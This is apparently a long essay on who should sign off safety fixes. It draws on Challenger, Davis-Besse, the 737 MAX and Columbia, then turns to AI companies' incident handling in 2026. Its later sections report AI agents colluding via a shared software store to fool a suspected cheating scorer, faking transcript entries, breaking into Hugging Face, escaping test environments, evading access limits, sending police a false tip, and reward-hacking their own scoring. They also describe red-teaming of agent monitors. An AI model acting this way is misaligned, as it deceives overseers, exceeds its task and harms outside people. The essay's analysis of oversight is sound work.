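The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to schedule, as she told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025). After working through more than 200,000 archived documents, she concluded that the Challenger accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". She calls the process that led to it the *normalisation of deviance* in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). Each time a booster came back damaged, engineers and managers first treated the damage as a new risk. They analysed it, found what looked like a local cause, and reclassified it as acceptable. They then judged the next case by that looser standard. Most flights came back with no damage, which made the bad ones look like isolated events.

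If Vaughan is right, an approver from outside the team would not have been enough. NASA already had a layered review before each launch, in which people from outside the booster group looked for flaws in its analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers relied on each group's own data and briefings. Although they had considerable organisational independence, they had very little technical independence, because they could challenge only what each group presented.

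On the night before launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, the pattern is clear: all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about one in 300. Vaughan reports that two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, made this comparison after the accident using data that had been available all along, so the reviewers did not need more knowledge of rocket seals to make it.

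Vaughan's account resembles the conflict-of-interest argument. She thinks pressure over cost and schedule affected what people at NASA regarded as reasonable before they consciously weighed anything, much like the unconscious bias in the auditor experiments. But her account suggests a different remedy, because a reviewer who has spent a career at NASA may accept the same damage as normal even with nothing to gain from the launch.

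Vaughan also writes that managers followed NASA's rules, whereas the commission found that Marshall broke the rule on reporting launch constraints. The disagreement matters because an approver can enforce a rule that people are breaking, but can do little about a bad judgement that complies with every rule.

### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident. Its owner, FirstEnergy, was responsible for both the fault and the fix. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which leaves a crust where it leaks and can eat through ordinary steel when wet. The fullest account is the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants.

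In 1996 plant staff opened a report on rust-coloured deposits on the reactor vessel's steel lid. They could inspect only 50% to 60% of the lid, and not its centre. Staff closed the report nearly three years later, partly because they assumed the hot lid would keep the acid dry and therefore harmless. They did not address the rust colour, a sign that steel was corroding.

Staff at Davis-Besse had good reason to recognise the corrosion, because in 1998 boric acid had corroded the nuts on one of the plant's valves and dissolved one completely. A Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons at an industry workshop in May 2001, including that red or brown deposits mean major corrosion. A year earlier, workers at the plant had found red-brown deposits flowing from the lid. They washed it with heated water and recorded the job as done "without deviations". The NRC's task force established that some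 deposits remained, and found no sign that anyone had inspected the centre of the lid afterwards. Larger access openings would have made inspection much easier, but the plant deferred adding them at least 11 times.

After another plant found dangerous cracks in tubes passing through its reactor lid, the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001. Inspecting meant shutting down, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until 16 February. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had relied on a flawed risk estimate that was too low. Even that estimate exceeded the risk the agency generally accepted. The NRC could have refused the delay on that basis, though it also had bad information. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed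 to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency while asking for the delay.

In March 2002 workers found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick. The lining was never meant to hold the reactor's pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

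The plant's earlier decisions to accept the deposits and restart did more damage than the delay, because each restart gave the acid another operating cycle to cause corrosion. The delay attracted most of the criticism, but it lasted less than seven weeks, and the corrosion had probably been going on for years. An inspection in December would have found much the same hole.

The NRC's task force named three causes: the plant, the industry and the NRC had not learned from earlier leaks; the plant had not given safety problems enough attention; and the NRC had not put together what it knew. It did not name conflict of interest as a cause. Its closest criticism about independence was that the NRC had accepted the industry's position without verifying key assumptions for itself. The task force was, however, part of the agency it was investigating. GAO, an outside reviewer, concluded that the NRC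 had left three underlying weaknesses unaddressed, including its lack of guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC objected that GAO's draft lacked a balanced perspective.

The plant could not approve its own restart this time. An NRC letter required it to stay shut, and a special oversight panel followed the repairs for two years before the agency approved the restart in March 2004. *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown*, by Public Citizen, which campaigns against nuclear power, reported that the plant shut down again one day later because of faulty valves that were not on the NRC's list of problems. The NRC reviewed 20 assessments by outside organisations and did not declare itself satisfied with FirstEnergy's organisational changes until 2009.

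### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. It used one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered it repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

Boeing was responsible for the fix and began rewriting the software. In the meantime, it relied on pilots. Early in November, Boeing issued a bulletin and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency directive telling crews how to cut power to the motor that was moving the tail. Neither document named MCAS. Both organisations knew these measures only contained the problem until a fix was ready, but they judged them good enough for passengers to keep flying.

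In an analysis completed that December, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left it uncorrected. This was a weaker case for grounding the aircraft than it sounds, because the estimate covered several decades and thousands of aircraft, most of which Boeing had not yet built. It implied a much smaller risk for the few hundred aircraft in service over the few months that new software should have taken. The estimate also depended on how often pilots would respond correctly.

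On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The crew had cut power to the tail motor, as the directive instructed, but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA, which could have grounded the aircraft in November, did so on 13 March, after most other major regulators.

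US law lets the FAA delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees, who act for the regulator. The majority staff of the House transportation committee called this "conflicted representation" in its final report in September 2020, and described cases in which such employees knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

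This is the most direct claim about independence in any of these inquiries, but it mostly concerns how the 737 MAX was originally approved. FAA officials themselves accepted the interim measures after the first crash. Other inquiries emphasised different problems. An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. FAA staff with no ties to Boeing would still have needed someone to tell them how MCAS worked. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the crew's handling of the emergency and a repair shop's miscalibration of a sensor.

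The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded for 20 months. When it approved the return to service on 18 November 2020, it required simulator training for pilots and software that compared two sensors and acted only once per event. Regulators from Canada, Brazil and Europe helped evaluate the new procedures and made their own decisions about their airspace. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of certifying each new 737 MAX as fit to fly.

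### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken open the left wing. Tanks had shed foam before without serious harm. NASA had long assumed that air would carry loose foam around the edge of the wing and that foam was too light to pierce it. The Return to Flight Task Group later noted that both assumptions were wrong. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit one of the boosters. NASA's managers asked for an analysis, then postponed its deadline until after Columbia's launch.

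The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. It recommended an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters, that would control technical requirements and all waivers to them and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under that arrangement, the manager of the booster project could not have waived his own launch constraint.

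NASA also submitted its fixes to outside review. In June 2003 its Administrator appointed two former astronauts to lead the task group that would judge whether NASA had carried out the 15 recommendations the investigation board wanted completed before another flight. On 27 June 2005 the group announced that NASA had met 12. Astronomy summarised the other three as eliminating debris that could damage the shuttle, hardening the shuttle against impacts, and developing a way to repair it in orbit.

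The group had no power to stop a launch. SpaceNews reported that the decision now belonged to the Administrator, Michael Griffin. NASA's engineers could not determine precisely how dangerous ice falling off the tank would be, but its senior managers agreed the risk was acceptable, according to Spaceflight Now. Discovery took off on 26 July. A piece of foam weighing about a pound came off a part of the tank that NASA had considered changing but left as it was. It missed the shuttle and the crew returned safely, but NASA did not fly another shuttle for almost a year.

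The Return to Flight Task Group had not advised against flying, so this case does not show that it should have had a veto. Its final report stated that the three unmet recommendations "should not imply that the Space Shuttle is unsafe", and described them as too challenging for NASA to meet in full. The group had judged whether the fix was complete, and left NASA to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. That division of work is sensible, provided that whoever accepts the risk is accountable for it. *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005) reports that seven of the 26 members added an annex blaming poor leadership and a loss of engineering rigour.

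The next launch is a better test of a veto. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer recorded that they opposed flying until engineers had redesigned another part of the foam. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew on 4 July and returned safely. If the two officials had held and used a veto, they would have delayed a safe flight, though one safe return does not prove that the risk was worth taking.

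The outside group did make the fault harder to forget. Five days before Challenger's launch, an unsolved problem disappeared from the records. The debris problem, however, was publicly recorded as "Not Met", and Griffin had to launch Discovery with that finding public.

### The limits of arguing from accidents

People study these cases because something went badly wrong. Many organisations approve their own repairs every day, and nobody holds an inquiry when the repair works. Suppose organisations approve nine out of ten fixes themselves, and independent approval makes no difference to whether a fix fails. Nine out of ten accidents caused by failed fixes would still follow self-approval. To learn whether independence helps, researchers would need the failure rate for each kind of approval, but accident reports cover only some of the failures.

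Even within one case, the safety record depends on when it ends. All six flights for which Mulloy waived the constraint returned safely, so someone reviewing his decisions a week before Challenger's launch could have found no accidents. Physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared relying on such a record to Russian roulette.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who starts from a burned joint will read every memo about that joint and few about the brakes, the engines or the heat shield. The reviewers in 1985 had warnings about all of these parts, and most of those warnings did not lead to an accident. Still, some of the O-ring evidence was strong, particularly the ring that burned to more than twice the predicted maximum depth.

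Studying successes would help. Vaughan (2024) describes her later book on air traffic control as a "negative case", about a system that mostly gets things right. But one success is no more useful than one failure for estimating a rate. The Columbia inquiry's findings were similar to hers on Challenger, but they don't independently confirm hers because she took part in the inquiry.

Each case also had several other causes. NASA had a launch schedule to keep, FirstEnergy wanted to avoid an extra shutdown, and Boeing had airlines waiting for aircraft. Critical information was missing, wrong or badly analysed. At Davis-Besse and with the 737 MAX, an outside regulator already had the legal power to refuse, so these cases are weak evidence that someone independent should have that power. They are better evidence that such a regulator needs its own data and the resolve to act on them. Challenger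 better supports separating the roles, since one manager both imposed the constraint and waived it, but his superiors might have waived it too.

AI companies could collect the evidence that accident reports lack. They could record every incident they close and have outsiders re-test a random sample, including fixes that seem to be working. To tell a 10% rate of false closure from a 5% rate with reasonable confidence, researchers would need to re-test about 430 incidents closed by the problem owner and as many closed by someone independent. A company might have that many minor incidents in a year, but no company should have that many serious ones, so several companies would have to pool their records of those.

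## Who declares a problem fixed inside AI companies

To compare incidents closed by problem owners with incidents closed by someone independent, a company would need to record who closed each one. Published company policies are little help because most concern the release of new models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. These policies typically identify dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the protections a model with those abilities must have.

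### Who may approve a release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or a designee, then decides whether to release the model and accepts the remaining risk. The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which also appoints the group's members.

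OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee gained authority in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured under conditions negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and it can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Its members do not report to the chief executive, but they still depend largely on OpenAI's staff for test results.

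An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved models together with the chief executive. In October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so one of the two approvers also helped lead the research that produced the models. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, partly to make its decisions more accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

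Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes reports on its models' overall risk and their *marginal* risk, meaning the risk they add to that already posed by other developers' models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk. Anthropic set up the trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose a majority of the company's directors. The rule sensibly brings in the most independent approvers when the company argues that a large risk is acceptable because others are taking it too, since that is a value judgement rather than a technical one.

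The other four companies have published less about who decides. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires an appropriate corporate governance body to approve a model's safety case as adequate before general release. A safety case is a written argument that the model is safe enough. An earlier version of the framework gave three internal councils as examples of such a body. Meta's February 2025 framework leaves approval to a leadership team, and Microsoft's framework from the same month leaves it to executive officers or their delegates. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns "risk owners" to particular risks. None of the four explains how an outsider could overrule these people.

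The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and these four companies also don't give anyone the job of closing an incident. xAI's comes closest: it envisages a review after a dangerous event "has been resolved", but does not identify who decides this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic's plan does so. Such a description can still leave open who has the authority to end the response.

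The loss of records in the clinic case falls far below these policies' thresholds, so no advisory group, trust or board committee would have to review it. The coding-agent team could close the incident through its ordinary engineering process without breaking any of the company's published safety commitments.

### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

Anthropic has publicly described how it responded to its cybersecurity incidents. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its old test records and stopped all cyber evaluations. It identified three incidents the next day. On 27 July it told the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the test environments.

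Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. This diagnosis affects who has to fix the problem. Anthropic's evaluation staff and Irregular could fix a badly configured test environment by closing the internet connection, but if the models' behaviour was also a cause, the teams that trained them would have to make changes too.

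One reason Anthropic gave for optimism was that its most recent model had stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. But the company warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison and promised to update the report if details changed.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. The actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain this case.

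*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic on 31 August 2026, describes the company's response. Anthropic paused outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and for several weeks stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. During the pause it built a classifier, a program that spots attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to more strongly isolated systems and asked partners to follow new rules, such as checking before each evaluation that the environment is sealed.

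By then both kinds of evaluation and most of the training were running again. Some high-risk training environments were still off, awaiting either manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic was also still fixing configuration faults in its own test environments, which models had exploited without compromising any outside system. Restarting in stages is reasonable if the new controls work, but the post does not identify who judged that they worked or who could have kept the evaluations from restarting.

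Anthropic restarted this work before it had finished its diagnosis. In the August post it already suspected the models of biased reasoning and recklessness. On 9 September it withdrew the July account, which it now thought had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The newest model had stopped its attack, which seemed encouraging, but when researchers reran it from points in the original record, it usually kept attacking, so the original result may have been luck.

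The September report also disclosed the fourth incident, from January, which staff had found while gathering files for METR. An outside reviewer's request for files can therefore improve an investigation before the reviewer reads them, because the company has to assemble a complete set.

Anthropic had not declared the incidents resolved before the August restart, and sealing the test environments would probably have prevented all four, whatever the models' motives, so it would be unfair to call the restart a false closure. The unfinished diagnosis matters more for training, because a training environment can reward recklessness even without an internet connection.

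On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited software flaws, submitted sensitive forms, got around access restrictions, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. In one case it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents, and notified the agencies and the White House. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

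These cases suggest that Anthropic's first response was too narrow. They do not show that the August controls had failed, because they came from a review that began in July. Anthropic had cut off internet access for some of its riskiest cyber evaluations, and it then extended this to all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) quotes the condition that Anthropic must first confirm that its security and monitoring measures can stop this kind of behaviour before the suspension ends.

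So Anthropic decides when the suspension ends. The quoted condition doesn't specify a person or committee, a pass mark or a date. It is also hard to test, because while the internet is off, engineers can try the controls only against simulated websites, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently. Turning the internet back on for a test would recreate some of the risk. A cautious company could first allow a few closely watched evaluations, and have an approver from outside the evaluation team decide in advance what result would end the trial.

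### Re-certifying the training environments

Anthropic's most detailed example of internal sign-off began before any of these disclosures. A reinforcement learning environment is a task with a way of scoring the model's attempts. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could check them. It had also found that some training runs accidentally scored the model's private reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thoughts.

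In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks. The people who had built each environment tested and fixed it, while separate quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass the new review before anyone could use it in training again.

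At least on paper, this separated fixing from approval, because an owner could not put an environment back into use without someone else certifying the fix. It also used the owners' knowledge, since they were most likely to know where a loophole was. But Anthropic has not disclosed who certified the environments, whether those people reported to the same managers as the owners, or whether a manager under pressure to resume training could overrule them. It also has not disclosed how many repaired environments failed re-certification, and if none did, the review may have been a formality.

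The weakest point seems to have been the dismissal of warnings. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and people decided whether each flag was right. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Dismissing a flag is an easy way to close an issue because nobody has to make a fix or show that it works.

Suppose a company has 1,000 training environments, 100 of them flawed. Its monitors correctly flag 90 of the flawed ones but also flag 90 sound ones. Half the flags are false, so reviewers get used to dismissing them. If they wrongly dismiss one true flag in five, 18 flawed environments go back into training, on top of the ten the monitors missed.

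The company could require a second person to approve every dismissal. If reviewers correctly dismiss 72 of the 90 false flags and wrongly dismiss 18 flawed environments, the second person has 90 dismissals to check. If the second person also misses one flaw in five, independently of the first reviewer, about four of the 18 flawed environments would still be dismissed. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 11 would still be dismissed.

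Anthropic's remedies are to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag and to work more closely with environment owners to make flags more accurate. The owners can explain why a flag is false, which should reduce pointless investigations. But they also have a reason to want fewer flags, so it would be safer to let them supply evidence than to let them decide whether to dismiss a flag.

An experiment at the company shows why these dismissals matter. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's production models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. A few flawed environments among thousands of good ones would presumably do much less damage than 80 together, but nobody has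 published how many would be safe.

### OpenAI's withdrawn and shelved models

OpenAI has also stopped work after incidents. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports a pause after the Hugging Face break-in. Europa Press describes another after OpenAI's agents attacked US government websites and flooded a United Nations site with requests. Two of OpenAI's release decisions bear more directly on who should sign off.

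In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the following month that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, users in a trial seemed to like the update, and no test specifically measured flattery. OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

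OpenAI could judge this fix without fully understanding the cause because it restored a version whose behaviour people already knew. The earlier decision to release was harder. The testers who noticed the problem could not stop the release, and the people who weighed their doubts against the trial results wanted to launch.

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is evidence against a simple version of the conflict-of-interest argument, because a company with strong commercial reasons to release a model held it back after its own tests, and no law forced it to.

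About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear from the new version number whether engineers had repaired the shelved model or replaced it. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate could have approved the release, and the board's committee could have halted it. Those rules do not show who found that the deception had stopped. The framework's formal thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves, so deception alone would not necessarily have triggered them.

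An outsider would need to know two things to judge whether the faults were gone: whether GPT-6.2 Astra was given the same tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and whether the engineers had trained against those tests. It would also help to know whether someone set the pass mark before seeing the results. In one page, a company can answer these questions and name the person who judged the results, without revealing how it trains its models.

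### Protecting the people who can refuse

An internal reviewer's independence depends heavily on who can dismiss them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

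The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence from the investigation. Companies need to protect secrets, and some information about a dangerous model could help attackers. Safety researchers are unusually exposed to such accusations because their work involves sensitive material and often people outside the company. Whatever happened in this case, a reviewer who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator has a reason to stay quiet.

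Written permission would remove some of that uncertainty. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for instance, allows employees to share confidential information. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, but it does not extend this protection to outside evaluators.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, recommended in 2015 that a bank's board or its risk committee approve the removal of the chief risk officer, and that the bank disclose the removal publicly. An AI company could apply this to its head of incident review. It could also require a board committee to examine the evidence before the company dismisses a more junior reviewer who has an unresolved objection to a fix. The company could still dismiss a reviewer who had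 leaked secrets, but the manager whose fix they had criticised would not make the decision.

### Internal audit and small teams

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, proposes a broader change. Each frontier AI company would have a team, independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board, that continually assesses how well the company manages risk. Internal auditors describe a company's defences as three lines, and this team would be the third. It could tell directors about problems that executives had missed or played down, and employees could take concerns to it.

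Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit costs money, slows work down, has little empirical evidence of benefits, and depends on auditors who are able and willing to find faults. An audit team could check whether the company followed its closure rules, for example by reopening a random sample of dismissed flags or asking whether a manager had overruled a verifier. It would probably not sign off individual fixes to a neural network. Checking compliance with the rules requires less knowledge of machine learning than judging a fix, though the auditors would need specialists for the hardest cases.

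It is hard to separate the people who fix a problem from those who approve the fix when only a few people understand the system. Suppose eight engineers know the clinic agent's training well enough to judge a repair. If the company makes two of them permanent reviewers, it loses a quarter of the engineers who could make the repair, and the reviewers' knowledge of the system may gradually become outdated. If all eight work on the fix, nobody with the same knowledge is left to check it.

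The company could instead choose the reviewers separately for each incident. Two of the eight would stay out of this repair, write held-out tests, and report to someone outside the product team until the incident closes. They would then return to their usual work, and two others would review the next repair. This provides technical independence and takes a modest amount of staff time. The organisational independence is weaker, because the reviewers may need a favourable verdict next month from the people whose repair they are reviewing now. Someone without that relationship should therefore give the final approval.

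Anthropic has already assigned identifiable employees to question their colleagues' work at least twice, though neither case involved closing an incident. For *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote the main assessment of whether the company's models might act against it, and two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote a separate internal review. Anthropic published both, along with a review by METR. For an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic asked an internal Stress-Testing Team to comment on whether the company had removed the right passages from the public version.

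Large AI companies can also move staff when they consider a problem urgent. In spring 2026 Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its previous work. Most of those engineers could not have judged a subtle fault in training, but they could have taken over other work from the few people qualified to do so, freeing two of those specialists to review a fix.

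## Outside investigators of AI incidents and the limits on them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the records, in the most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far. They learned a lot about what the agents had done, but the terms of their work did not let them judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

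### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. According to METR, an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. ExploitGym includes these programs unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is usable.

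From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly cut off from the others. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. They noticed that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the internal store from which they downloaded software. About 1,200 agents later used it as a message board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would search their transcripts for cheating, so they began working together to fool it. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others learned to fake entries in their own transcripts. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys on the open internet. The agents hoped records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how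 the scorer worked. By the next afternoon they were running their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat.

### Six days at OpenAI

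METR published a proposal for investigating this kind of incident on 28 July and agreed terms with OpenAI the next day. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August.

The agreement listed seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May, or the continuation of their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

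The outside investigators' remit did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI wrote a separate report that drew partly on their work, but they did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. It was also not their job to find out who at OpenAI would approve the repairs, or on what evidence. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI has reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. A slowdown gives engineers time to find a fix, but someone still has to decide when they have found one.

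Within the agreed scope, OpenAI was fairly open. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts picked by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection was useful for studying the attackers but could badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how typical they were. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

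The investigators then checked whether this set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other investigators should copy this method because it uses one set of records to find gaps in another, although it is not foolproof here, since OpenAI supplied both sets.

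Other limits were harder to overcome. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not run. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either. The 1,300 transcripts were also far too long to read in full. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, or about eleven years of full-time work for three people.

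The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, an OpenAI model whose copies made up the other 5% or so of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out, and they checked what they could by hand. METR could have reduced this risk by using another company's model for some of the analysis, if OpenAI had allowed the transcripts to leave its systems.

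OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the research model. The investigators wrote that, apart from the redactions they had pointed out, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. The training details would matter much more to someone trying to work out why the model behaved as it did.

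### What judging the repair would take

METR's July proposal was more ambitious than the investigation that followed. The Decoder reports that the proposal included a root-cause analysis. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

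To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in, and interviews with staff. At OpenAI they got most of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they did not get access to the main model.

An OpenAI researcher told the team that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board. The agreement did not allow the team to investigate this. If the researcher is right, OpenAI could prevent a repeat of the July attack by isolating its agents properly and removing the impossible tasks, but the model could still join another agent's scheme that reached it by a different route.

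An investigator could test this by giving the model new tasks, held out from training, in which another agent asks for help with something forbidden. The investigator could then see whether a copy retrained without the collaboration exercises refused more often. This would take computing power, access to the training environments and a lot of staff time. OpenAI's engineers could do the retraining, as long as the investigator supplied the held-out tasks.

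Outsiders have come closer to checking a repair when they test safeguards. In October 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. These exercises show that companies can let outsiders attack their defences without publishing the details. But monitoring is a form of containment, so testing a monitor gives little evidence about whether the agent would still try to misbehave.

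Interviews are only useful if employees feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and one of them linked the dismissal to contact with METR. Other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an investigator.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

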